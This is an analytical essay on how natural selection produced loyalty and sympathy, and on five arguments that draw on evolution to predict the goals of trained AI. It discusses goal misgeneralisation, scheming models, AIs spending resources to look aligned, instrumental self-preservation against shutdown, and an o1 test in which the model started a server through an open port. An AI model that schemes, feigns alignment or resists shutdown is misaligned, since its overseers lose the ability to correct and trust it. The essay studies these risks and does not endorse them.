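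Many critics also say that successful cases of group selection are kin selection under another name. In the example, on average, 80 per cent of a giver's fellow group members are givers, compared with 20 per cent of a keeper's. The difference, 0.6, is the relatedness between group members for this trait. Hamilton's rule then predicts an advantage of 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 for givers, the same as the difference between 1.40 and 0.60 found by counting by groups.

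Relatedness in Hamilton's rule doesn't require anyone to favour close relatives. Choi and Bowles deny that their result depends on such favouritism, since the individuals in their simulation mate at random within groups and often migrate. But most of them stay where they were born, and the winners' children fill the losers' land, both of which make group members more genetically alike than they would be by chance. Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition* makes this point about Bowles's earlier work on war, which relied on group members sharing many genes.

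The kin-selection reading seems mathematically correct, but it can make the dispute look more settled than it is. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the most general version of Hamilton's rule covers every case of natural selection, including those that have nothing to do with family, so writing a result as rb > c doesn't show what caused it. *The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak and colleagues, 2010) went further and described the "rise and fall" of inclusive fitness theory, which prompted a reply signed by more than a hundred biologists.

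The two sides can investigate whether human groups were different enough, for long enough, for evolution to favour loyalty that disadvantages the individual. Whether such loyalty evolves also depends on who competes with whom. If a group can't grow, a child who survives because of a neighbour's help takes a place that another child from the same group could have had, which can cancel the benefit of helping. In the simulation, war removed this obstacle because the winners' children could settle on the losers' land.

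Selection favours selfish preferences when individuals meet partners at random, never meet them again and can't see one another's preferences. It can favour loyalty when help tends to reach others who share the helper's genes or values, or who will return it. This loyalty is usually to "my family" or "my group", so it is defined in relation to the individual who holds it.

### Concern for everyone

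Impartial concern, which counts a stranger's suffering as much as a sister's, is harder to explain this way. A random stranger has a relatedness of 0 and may never return a favour, so giving to him in the game is a net loss of 1. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, tolerant altruists were the rarest of the four types in both the peaceful and the warlike conditions. The commentary that Bownds quotes calls them "philanthropists", but even they contributed only to their own group.

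*Homo moralis* is still partial, although its question, "what if we both did this?", sounds impartial. The imagined result is the individual's own fitness, and "both" covers only the two players. The weight on the question is also limited by how often people meet others with the same preferences, and full weight would be stable only if they always did.

Selection could still have supplied some of the capacities that lead people to care about outsiders. A photograph of a crying child on another continent can trigger sympathy that evolved among relatives and friends. People can also reason about what they feel. A man who demands help because he is in pain has given a reason that applies equally to anyone else in pain, and if he notices this, he may find it hard to explain why only his own people deserve help.

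Culture can then spread the conclusion or suppress it. Choi and Bowles say ample evidence shows that teaching and experience can redirect or override parochial feelings. The speed of some moral changes also points to culture. Britain was a leading slave-trading nation in the 1780s and banned the trade in 1807. Politics and economics also played a part, but human genes can't have changed much in one generation.

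The most plausible explanation is that selection built sympathy and the ability to reason, and culture and argument then extended them to people even when helping those people brought no evolutionary advantage. The extension is uneven. In the United States, a few hundred people a year give a kidney to a stranger without asking for anything in return, but most living donors give to a relative, partner or friend.

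## The arguments from evolved drives to the goals of trained AI

Natural selection gave people hunger, a fear of heights, loyalty to their friends and sympathy that sometimes extends to strangers. Writers on AI have drawn at least five arguments from this history: two that AI systems may have aims their developers didn't intend, one that AIs will behave selfishly, and two that the comparison with evolution gives less cause for worry than people think. Each has a different weak point, which is easiest to see with the premises written out.

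### A learned goal can differ from the training objective

1. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes.
2. It produced humans, who make plans and mostly pursue other things.
3. Gradient descent also favours one measured quantity, and it can also produce systems that make plans.
4. So a trained system may pursue something other than what its training measured.

Hubinger and colleagues make this argument, and one good example is enough to support its modest conclusion. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo 2025), a companion to the *AI 2027* scenario, gives one that doesn't involve evolution. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find a piece of cheese in small virtual mazes, always putting the cheese somewhere in the top-right part of the maze. When they later put it elsewhere, the network went straight past the cheese towards the top-right corner.

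In training, finding the cheese and heading for the top-right corner earned the same reward. A stranger goal, such as "get the cheese if it is in the top-right corner, and otherwise avoid it", would have earned it too. Kokotajlo thinks the network learned to head for the corner because that concept was easier for it to pick up, but he calls predicting such things more an art than a science.

One can also doubt that a trained network pursues anything. Carlsmith describes a sceptic who calls a model "goal-directed" only in the sense that it reliably gets high reward in training, and who doesn't predict that its behaviour elsewhere will serve a single goal. Carlsmith's example of a mixed case is AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft. It adapts to many situations in ways that help it win, but is brittle in other respects.

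The doubt is reasonable for the cheese network, whose "goal" may be just a habit of moving up and to the right. It is less convincing when a system gets around an obstacle nobody prepared it for. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had failed to start one of the servers, but the model found a port they had left open, started the server and finished the task. This is some evidence that the model was pursuing a goal, but not of what its ultimate goal was.

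### The learned goals will be strange

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a much stronger conclusion:

1. Developers cannot give a model a desire directly. They can only reward behaviour they observe.
2. The link between the rewarded behaviour and the resulting desires is complicated, and developers cannot foresee or fully correct the results.
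3. Once a model has more control over its surroundings than it had in training, it will find new ways to satisfy its desires.
4. Very few of the desires it might have, pursued with superhuman ability, would leave people alive and well.
5. So a superhuman AI built with present methods will very probably be a disaster.

They illustrate this with the taste for sweet food, which once led people to energy-rich meals. When people gained more control over what they ate, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no energy or nutritional value. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's desires could be as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail. If developers reward a model whenever people express approval, it might later discover that it can get more approval by drugging people.

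The philosopher William MacAskill objects to the premise that developers can do so little about the results. Developers try to produce models that behave well in unfamiliar environments, whereas evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would spread their genes in such environments. Developers can observe a model in many environments, including some designed to expose its faults. They can also shape its behaviour in more detail than evolution could, and look inside it to a limited extent. And they can train it not to seek power or copies of itself, while evolution strongly rewarded the desire to replicate.

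A defender of the book replies that Yudkowsky and Soares never relied so heavily on evolution. On this reading, they use the comparison, along with examples from AI, to show that even one training run has complicated results. Their separate claim that developers can't find and fix what goes wrong depends on problems that appear only after a model has thought for a long time, tried to correct itself or built new AIs. Another reader answers that the book doesn't distinguish one training run from the whole development process that carefully, and that MacAskill's reading is therefore fair.

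The defence clarifies the argument, but it leaves the most important claim with little support from evolution. Offering sucralose to early humans would soon have shown that they liked it, but nobody watching them eat fruit would have thought of offering it. Some situations are also almost impossible to stage. A researcher couldn't convincingly make someone emperor of the galaxy to see how they would behave, and may not be able to convincingly give an AI the chance to take over.

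Carlsmith discusses the problem for curiosity and the desire for power, which are often proposed as learned drives because they help with many tasks. Their usefulness within an episode doesn't explain why a model would want knowledge or power after the episode ends. Developers could also add episodes in which seeking power lowers the reward. But they may not think of every drive that needs such training, and the training is less reliable once a model understands that it is being trained.

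If learned desires are as hard to foresee as the book claims, the human fear of death and tribal feelings are poor guides to what an AI will want. Someone who accepts this argument can't also use the human case to predict that AIs will value their own survival for its own sake.

### Whether more training would replace the proxies

Perhaps people want things other than fitness only because evolution hasn't had long enough. Carlsmith explores this possibility by imagining that selection on humans continues for vastly longer. Suppose that people go on competing to leave descendants for millions of years, and that they know exactly how genes spread. At least three kinds of people might do well:

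- people who want to spread their genes for its own sake
- people with better-adjusted versions of present desires, who long for large families and lose interest in whatever gets in the way
- people who want something else entirely, such as a world that follows their religion in ten thousand years' time, and who have many children because the religion will need members.

Robin Hanson predicts that our descendants will come to value having descendants, which describes people who want to spread their genes. But if everyone on the list leaves the same number of children, selection does not favour one kind over another.

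Evolution might favor people who simply long for children over the religious planners, because longing takes less thought. The planners have to keep working out that children serve their plan and watch for a time when something else would serve it better. Carlsmith thinks scheming models would have a similar disadvantage, since they must reason about their training and about when to stop cooperating. But many distant aims would give someone a reason to have children, and some of those aims may be simpler than a finely adjusted set of family feelings.

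The planners' religious aim could also drift into a desire for world empire over the generations, since people who wanted an empire would have just as many children. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the point that if a goal's only effect in training is to make a model perform well, gradient descent can turn it into any other goal with the same effect.

Even extreme selection doesn't determine whether the resulting goal is self-directed. Wanting to spread one's own genes or have children of one's own is self-directed, or indexical, but wanting the world to follow a certain religion is impersonal.

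In a second thought experiment, Carlsmith imagines training that takes place within one very long life. A trillionaire offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in a desert for a million years. Throughout this time, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, making what he just did more likely whenever he stacks better than expected and less likely whenever he stacks worse. He wants the money for good causes, so he stacks as well as he can from the start. One might therefore expect the machine to improve his skill and leave his values alone.

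Carlsmith doubts that it would. After a million years the man might well love the finer points of stacking and feel revulsion at a badly placed brick, because his skills, habits of attention and values aren't neatly separate. Carlsmith has a similar worry about an animal-rights activist who works for decades on a factory farm to earn money for the cause, while the same kind of machine makes her more efficient. She might still donate at the end, but she would probably have become much less soft-hearted towards the animals in front of her. If models resemble these people, they may come to value for its own sake something they first did only as a means.

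Kokotajlo asks what further training would do to Agent-3, a fictional AI in the *AI 2027* scenario that can do the work of a research engineer. A model that pursues any aim other than reward will sometimes get less reward as a result, and training should then weaken that aim. This suggests that a capable model would end up wanting reward itself. But people learn from reward signals in their brains all their lives, and few care only about those signals. Kokotajlo's closest examples of people who do are drug addicts and those who deliberately put their own happiness above everything else.

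Alternatively, Agent-3 might keep some proxies. Kokotajlo suggests curiosity, a drive to gather resources and something like boredom, since repetition is often a sign of being stuck. An AI trained on thousands of video games might even like making scores go up, and lose interest in its work if someone added a score counter to its screen.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas and Eli, estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds could be prominent at once, so the estimates can add up to more than 100 per cent.

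| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies, including goals useful for most purposes | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |

They say they are extremely uncertain, and their estimates for reward differ by a factor of ten even though they were imagining the same AI. Thomas's 80 per cent is for a category that includes a fondness for score counters as well as a desire for power, so even that figure isn't a forecast of self-preservation.

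### Competition will favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses evolution differently. His argument doesn't depend on any likeness between evolution and training, because he expects natural selection to act on AIs themselves:

1. Natural selection acts wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others.
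2. AIs will meet these conditions.
3. Competition between companies and between armed forces will weaken safety measures, which leaves natural selection to decide which AIs spread.
4. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and AI development isn't one of the exceptions.
5. So the most influential AIs will behave selfishly.

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that making some AIs safe isn't enough, because less scrupulous ones will outcompete them. He adds that many generations of AI could pass within one human generation, so selection could change AIs very quickly.

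The selection Hendrycks describes happens among competing AIs, not within one model during training. It begins when companies choose which models to deploy, copy and build on. During training, gradient descent moves a model's weights towards higher reward, whether or not the change will help the model spread. A model could finish training with no interest in its own future and still spread because customers like it.

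Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, whether or not it is intended. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. This causes about a quarter of cub deaths, and the lions don't need to understand what they gain. In the same sense, Hendrycks says, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly without any intent. A translation program whose only goal was good translation would be selfish in this sense if it took work from translators as it spread. He does expect many AIs to protect themselves, but his reason is that an AI can't achieve its goals if it stops working.

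His conditions for natural selection may also be too easy to meet. *the selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls them the bare minimum. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith separates clear cases of natural selection from marginal ones by asking, for example, how accurately things copy themselves and how much a small alteration changes their fitness. Computer viruses are a marginal case because, although the most infectious ones survive, they often don't mutate.

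One of Hendrycks's examples, the web browser, seems marginal too. Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out, but engineers designed each new feature in the hope that people would want it. Competition among AIs could still be fierce in a marginal case, but the traits it favoured would depend heavily on what people chose to reward, which affects the premise that selection will favour selfishness.

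*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models that dependence mathematically. In the model, AIs belong to lineages, such as families of models that share weights and infrastructure. An aligned AI uses a fraction of its resources to provide a service to humans, while a self-directed one uses everything to produce more AIs. If the service only makes humanity better off, all lineages share the benefit, and the lineages that provide it grow more slowly than those that don't. Alignment can spread only if humans give something extra to the AIs that help.

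Suppose humans reward an aligned AI with probability s, and reward a self-directed one by mistake with probability 1 − s. The difference between these probabilities, r = 2s − 1, measures how well humans target their rewards. If a reward is worth a fraction B of what an AI ordinarily produces, selection favours complete alignment when

rB ≥ c

Lo and Zhao point out the similarity to Hamilton's rule, with targeting, r, in place of relatedness. If helping costs an AI 10 per cent of its resources and the reward is worth 20 per cent, r must be at least one half. Humans must then reward at least three quarters of the aligned AIs and at most a quarter of the others.

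Some alignment can survive even without these rewards, because it works as a kind of insurance. Now and then a whole lineage fails at once, perhaps because of a fault in its shared weights, and humans decide which AIs to restore. Let p be the probability of such a failure in each generation of AIs, and let a be the lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by the humans' ability to restore it. The share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

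p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r

or zero if this comes out negative, and one if it comes out above one. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The next term allows for self-directed AIs that humans restore by mistake, and the last for AIs that recover without human help. If failures have a probability of 0.02 and helping costs 10 per cent of an AI's resources, the formula gives these results:

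| Accuracy of human targeting (s) | Lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to humans' (a) | Aligned share of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 15% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0% |

If humans target perfectly and AI lineages cannot restore themselves, a lineage with no aligned AIs dies out at its first failure. A lineage that is 20 per cent aligned avoids this and loses only 2 per cent of its growth in ordinary generations. But the protection disappears if humans target correctly only 85 per cent of the time, or if the AIs become a quarter as good as humans at restoring themselves.

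Neither condition is sure to last. AIs may invest in their own recovery, and judging AIs takes effort from the people who do it, while everyone shares the benefit. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, humans punish AIs that they judge to be self-directed by cutting their growth, and they judge wrongly 10 per cent of the time. Alignment does best when the cut is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, self-directed AIs grow faster than aligned ones, and above it the best strategy is to spend resources on looking aligned, because truly aligned AIs are sometimes punished by mistake.

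The thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and the model covers AIs' behaviour but not their goals. It still weakens Hendrycks's premise that selection among AIs will favour selfishness, because what selection favours depends on how people respond to helpful AIs. It also supports part of his worry, because the incentive to help people shrinks as AIs become less dependent on them.

### Evolution succeeded with humans

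*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a LessWrong post, treats the human case as good news:

1. Evolution optimised for something like the number of copies of a species' genes.
2. If intelligence had led a species' aims disastrously away from this, the species would have died out.
3. Humans are instead extremely numerous, and many still have a deep desire for children.
4. So, by its own measure, evolution succeeded in aligning intelligent creatures, and AI developers might succeed too.

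The post estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher on this measure than a typical species of great ape. It also argues that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or by relatives of elephants, and nobody has found any. The post concedes that if our own ancestors had lost interest in reproducing, we couldn't be here to ask the question, which is why the missing ruins of other species matter. But the missing ruins are weak evidence, since it may be that no other species became intelligent enough to build cities.

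Commenters mainly dispute the premise that evolution optimises for the number of gene copies. They argue that evolution favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even when this harms the species. One of them imagines a gene whose carriers always reproduce more than the rest of their species, even though each extra copy of the gene makes everyone reproduce less.

Some numbers show what would happen. Suppose that each animal originally leaves one surviving offspring, so the population is stable. Carriers always leave 10 per cent more than non-carriers, but by the time every animal has the gene, it has halved everyone's reproduction. Each animal then leaves

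1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55

surviving offspring, and the population falls by almost half in every generation. The gene still takes over, because carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage.

The post's author answers that humans aren't a failure by any reasonable measure, so the exact measure doesn't matter. He adds that species also compete with each other, so selection can work against genes that ruin their own species. His critics reply that far more selection happens among genes within a species than between species. They also object to picking a remarkable outcome afterwards and calling it the goal of the search, since no search could fail by that standard.

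The post is right that intelligence hasn't destroyed humanity's ability to reproduce. But it also argues that the mechanisms behind reproduction can fail in most individuals without affecting the species, because others have enough children. The developers of a powerful AI may not be able to tolerate individual failures, since one system with the wrong aims might do enormous damage.

The premise that people still want children is more useful to an optimist. If a model's drives last as well as people's have, it may keep wanting what its training rewarded, such as pleasing the person it is talking to. That would be reassuring if the training rewarded the right things. The premise gives no reason to expect that the model will want to survive.

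### AI never evolved, so it has no wish to survive

Some sceptics about AI risk reject the comparison with a simpler argument:

1. Animals try to stay alive because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so.
2. Developers don't make AI by natural selection.
3. So an AI has no wish to survive unless its developers give it one.

The premise that AI doesn't come from natural selection is correct as a description of gradient descent, although Hendrycks would say that selection begins once AIs compete to spread. The argument's larger gap is its unstated assumption that only natural selection or a deliberate choice by developers could lead an AI to protect itself. The usual reply is that survival is useful for almost any goal.

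Suppose an AI is running a month-long chemistry experiment and wants it to succeed. The experiment has a 90 per cent chance of success if the AI keeps running, but no chance if someone switches the AI off on the tenth day and nobody takes over. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though neither evolution nor its developers gave it a fear of death.

But the AI is like the wartime surgeon who stays safe for the sake of the wounded. Its reason to survive disappears once the experiment is finished, or if an equally good AI would take over at once. The reply therefore supports survival only as an instrumental goal.

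How long an AI has a reason to survive depends on how far ahead its other goals reach. An AI that cares only about the next five minutes has little use for surviving until tomorrow. Carlsmith has a hazy intuition that training on episodes of a month or a year would make goals with no time limit more likely, partly because the model would get used to thinking about distant consequences. Developers also want their models to care about the future in some ways. For example, a model should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

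An instrumental goal can also turn into a final one. Kokotajlo describes a model that at first gathers information and resources because it reasons each time that they will help it be helpful. This reasoning uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes it and leaves the drive to gather them. Appetite similarly leads animals to eat without having to work out why they should.

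Survival could become a goal in the same way, but this seems less likely than it does for information or resources. A habit of looking things up can earn reward in thousands of different tasks, whereas a habit of avoiding shutdown could earn it only in tasks where shutdown was a real possibility and the model could act to prevent it.

Developers might also unintentionally give a model a wish to survive. Kokotajlo suggests that models may absorb stereotypes from their training text, including science fiction about powerful AIs, although later training might remove the effect. A wish to survive acquired this way would come indirectly from evolution, because people wrote the text and evolution made people fear death. Whether a model acquired it would depend on what the text contained, and the same text also has many characters who sacrifice themselves.

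### Which arguments predict a kind of goal

| Argument | What it predicts about an AI's goals |
|---|---|
| A learned goal can differ from the training objective | Only that a mismatch is possible |
| The learned goals will be strange | A mismatch that is likely and harmful, of a kind nobody can foresee |
| Competition will favour selfish AIs | Behaviour that spreads an AI or its lineage, whatever the AI wants |
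| Evolution succeeded with humans | A small mismatch, or none that matters |
| AI never evolved | No survival drive, though the usual reply adds survival as a means |

None of the five arguments predicts that training a single model will make it value its own survival for its own sake, or make it loyal to AIs as a group. The argument from competition comes closest to predicting a self-directed drive, but it applies to AIs that have already spread through the world, and even then a model could spread by wanting only to do its job. The argument that AI never evolved concerns a particular kind of goal, but it predicts that AI will lack that goal.

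## How gradient descent differs from natural selection

Most of these arguments depend on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection. The two are mathematically similar because both make many small changes in whatever direction currently improves some measure. But selection changed genomes, while training changes the network itself, and people choose what training rewards.

### Where the two are alike

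Biologists predict how selection will change a population with an equation that Russell Lande introduced in the 1970s:

Δz = Gβ

Here z is a list of the population's average traits, such as leg length and tail length in wolves, and Δz is how much they change in one generation. The list β gives the strength of selection on each trait as a slope. For a single trait, *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines this slope as how fast the logarithm of mean fitness rises as the average trait increases.

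G is a table of the population's genetic variation. It contains the variance of each trait, which measures how much wolves differ in that trait for genetic reasons, and the covariance of each pair of traits, which measures how much the same genes affect both.

Suppose leg length and tail length each have a genetic variance of 4 cm², and their covariance is 3 cm². Each extra centimetre of leg raises a wolf's relative fitness by 0.1, and tail length makes no difference. In one generation, the averages change by

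legs: 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0 = 0.4 cm

tails: 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0 = 0.3 cm

Tails grow even though long tails don't help, because many of the genes for long legs also lengthen tails. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* calls this the indirect response to selection. If short tails helped as much as long legs, legs would grow by only 0.1 cm and tails would shrink by 0.1 cm, a quarter of the change expected if different genes controlled the two traits. So G can slow a population's evolution, and it can also turn it away from the direction in which fitness rises fastest, as *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* explains in a study of red deer. If the wolves had no genetic differences in tail length, selection could not change their tails.

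The rule for gradient descent, in its more common notation, is

Δθ = −η∇L

where θ again stands for the weights, L is the error (or "loss"), ∇L is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and η is the step size. The important difference from Lande's equation is that η, a single number, has replaced G. Any weight can move if moving it would reduce the error, whether or not there was any variation in it beforehand.

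Gradient descent has side effects on a network's behaviour, though not on its weights, because each weight affects many outputs. Training a model to give shorter answers, for example, may also make it sound less friendly. But the developer can notice this and reward friendliness too.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both rules from an equation that describes how any average changes:

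Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ̄ is the average of some trait θ, and w is relative fitness. The first term is the change due to some individuals leaving more offspring than others. The second is the change due to offspring differing from their parents. Suppose half the wolves have legs 2 cm longer than the other half, and the long-legged wolves have a relative fitness of 1.1 while the others have 0.9. If the young exactly resemble their parents, the second term is zero and the average leg length rises by 0.1 cm.

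Multiplying a slope by a variance gives the same number. Fitness rises by 0.1 per centimetre of leg length, and the variance in leg length is 1 cm², which gives 0.1 cm. This is Lande's equation for one trait. Frank then imagines the individuals becoming more and more alike, until there is effectively only one. The slope across the population becomes the slope at a single point, and something else has to replace the variance. In gradient descent, that is the step size the programmer chose.

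Frank's general law is Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f pushes towards better performance, M determines how far that push moves each parameter, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. He presents this as a mathematical structure, not a hypothesis that an experiment could test.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that this general law only classifies algorithms. It can label an algorithm's parts without showing what kind of reproduction or mortality would make a population behave that way. Grimmer tries to show this directly and finds that stochastic gradient descent, the usual version that estimates the slope from a sample of the data, faithfully simulates evolution if a particular kind of random noise is added. The widely used Adam optimiser also needs a small change to its momentum term. These results apply to asexual populations, so they fit bacteria better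 than sexually reproducing animals such as wolves.

The average traits of a wolf population move toward higher fitness, even though no individual wolf knows which direction that is. This is enough to answer the complaint that evolution is blind trial and error and so has nothing in common with training. But the equations apply equally well to leg lengths and network weights, so they don't show what kind of mind either process will produce. That depends on what the parameters do.

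### Genomes and networks

A genome affects what a person wants only by building a brain, which then learns for decades. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so genes can't specify them one by one. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network's connections directly.

Many critics of the comparison think this is its main fault. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, proposes a different one (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's):

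| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that developers write for training and running a model |
| Learning within one lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

Evolution doesn't appear in the table because the engineers who write the code have taken its place.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) use the same point against Yudkowsky and Soares. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network. It wouldn't be surprising if the network had quirks that nobody could predict from the outer program's objective, but that would reveal little about how well one could predict a network from its own training data.

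Frank uses a simple model from Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan to show how selection works when individuals also learn. Each individual inherits a string of 20 ones and zeros, and only one string out of about a million brings success. Without learning, a string with 19 correct digits is no better than one with none, so selection can't favor strings that are nearly right. If individuals can change digits at random during their lives, those who start close to the right string are more likely to find it and leave more offspring. The offspring inherit the string their parents started with rather than the one they learned, which Frank calls nonheritable learning. Selection therefore gradually produces individuals who are good at learning the answer. In ordinary AI training, by contrast, each improvement stays in the weights and the next step builds on it.

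Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what a generation of animals learns is lost when that generation dies. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that this is misleading about evolutionary history. Some knowledge certainly does survive, as when young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers. But this knowledge passes from one brain to another without entering the genome, so selection still shapes desires only indirectly.

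If learning within a lifetime is the better parallel, the link between training and values looks closer. Someone who grew up loving a dog will probably want there to be dogs in the future. Barnett and colleagues say that a child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too, and they conclude that you do get what you train for.

That conclusion is too strong. Many children learn to follow their parents' rules only when someone is watching. Children also have inborn rewards that make them care about praise and company. A snake with human intelligence would lack those rewards and would probably learn very different values from the same teachers. The genome may therefore determine what an upbringing can achieve, even if it contributes only a small amount of information.

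Even someone who designed those inborn rewards deliberately could be surprised by the results. An engineer building the first humans might give them hunger, pain, curiosity and a liking for company, each for a sensible reason, and see them do well in tests on the savannah. A hundred thousand years later, their descendants could be satisfying their curiosity by exploring imaginary worlds on a screen, caring intensely about tattoos and football teams, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Byrnes says he has no idea whether the kind of AI development he expects would be easier or harder to make safe, and he doesn't offer his analogy as reassurance.

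Another reply is that language models also learn after training, without any change to their weights. A user can explain the rules of an invented card game, and the model will play it for the rest of the conversation. So gradient descent, like evolution, has built something that learns. Byrnes grants that one can describe GPT-3 this way, but he doubts that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence. The resemblance is also limited, because a newborn has almost no knowledge of the world, while a trained model starts each conversation with a vast amount, along with whatever aims its training gave it.

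The genome objection most weakens the argument that learned goals will be strange, because the unpredictability of human desires came partly from an indirect route that training doesn't take. It also weakens any direct inference from human self-concern to AI self-concern. Babies are born with pain and hunger tied to their own bodies, and their later attachment to their own lives builds on those signals. A model has no such inborn signals. Its developers choose its rewards, and a reward for a correct proof doesn't depend on the model's continued existence.

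The objection does not affect the most modest argument, which is that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this point, though it disputes the comparison on nearly every other ground.

### The missing concept of fitness

Even if genes could have shaped human desires in fine detail, early humans had no concept of a gene and so could not want to spread their genes. In Lande's equation, that desire is a trait with no variation, so selection could not favour people who had more of it.

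Hubinger and colleagues give a related reason. People learn about food and pain through their senses, so a gene for liking sweet things can rely on the brain to recognise sweetness. Early humans would not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or felt. To make them care about it, the genome would have had to contain the whole idea, including how their actions affected their genetic success.

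Alex Turner, an AI researcher, applies the same reasoning to one person's life. He suggests that a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. A girl who thinks of a lollipop, asks for it and enjoys it will come to value lollipops. If she never thinks about genetic fitness, she can't come to value it, however many pleasant experiences she has.

Language models read about honesty, helpfulness, neural networks and reward during pretraining, before developers begin rewarding them for good answers, so the concept of being helpful is already available when the rewards start. By contrast, people who learn about genes at school already have a full set of other desires by then, which may be one reason so few of them adopt genetic fitness as a goal.

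Early humans had no concept of fitness, so they had no realistic chance of wanting it. Their case is therefore poor evidence that a model can't learn to want what its training rewards when it has a concept of what is being rewarded.

Having a concept doesn't guarantee that training will make it the model's goal. A model that understands helpfulness may also understand "whatever the graders will approve of" and "a high score". If pursuing any of the three would produce the same answers in training, the model's wide knowledge increases the number of goals it could learn. Some of the intended concepts are also unclear to the people who use them. Philosophers disagree about what makes an action right, so a model could learn a version of rightness that matches its developers' judgments in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones.

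The missing-concept objection is even less reassuring about self-preservation. Selection had to protect rabbits with separate fears of hawks and foxes because rabbits can't think about death in general. A language model can describe what it would mean for someone to shut it down or replace it. This doesn't show that the model wants to prevent either, but lacking the concept is no longer an obstacle to such a goal.

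### Breeding as a closer comparison

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is, because developers can deliberately shape what they produce. He imagines people breeding other people to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. He thinks the people bred this way would quite likely have both traits, at least within the current range of human abilities.

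The best-known experiment of this kind began in the Soviet Union in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. Experimenters offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and bred only from the tamest, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They called a fox "elite" if it sought people out, whimpering for attention and licking them as a dog would. Lyudmila Trut, who took over after Belyaev's death, reported in 1999 that 18 per cent of pups were elite by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the time she was writing.

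Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, and the researchers thought selection for tameness had produced these traits too. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this. The foxes descended from animals that Canadian farmers had been breeding for fur since the nineteenth century, and some of the supposedly new traits were present before Belyaev began. So the experiment didn't start with truly wild foxes, which weakens the evidence that tameness brings a whole set of other changes. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the increase in tameness itself.

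Breeders can also remove drives that natural selection strongly favoured. A wild hen that didn't sit on her eggs would have no chicks. But a sitting hen stops laying, so farmers bred from hens that seldom sat, and many modern laying hens hardly ever do. A sufficiently capable creature therefore won't always end up with the drives that served its ancestors' reproduction. Its drives depend heavily on who does the selecting and for what.

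Selective breeding can also go wrong. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, mentions two cases. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate more of one another's larvae instead of limiting their breeding. When breeders selected the individual hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

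The pessimist takes these cases to show that selecting for one thing can produce something else. The optimist answers that they would surprise only a breeder who hadn't thought carefully about what she was selecting for. The hens' later history supports the optimist. When breeders selected whole cages of productive hens instead of the best individuals, they got birds that lived together more peacefully and laid more eggs. But the breeders could see the pecking, and they might not have corrected a fault they couldn't observe.

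Tigers' orange coats are conspicuous to people but not to deer, which can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, but it didn't hide them from animals that can tell the two colors apart. A developer's tests may have similar blind spots, so a model could look right on every test and still have aims that nobody would want. On this view, a model's aims are also less constrained than those of a dog, which remains a social mammal however much people breed it.

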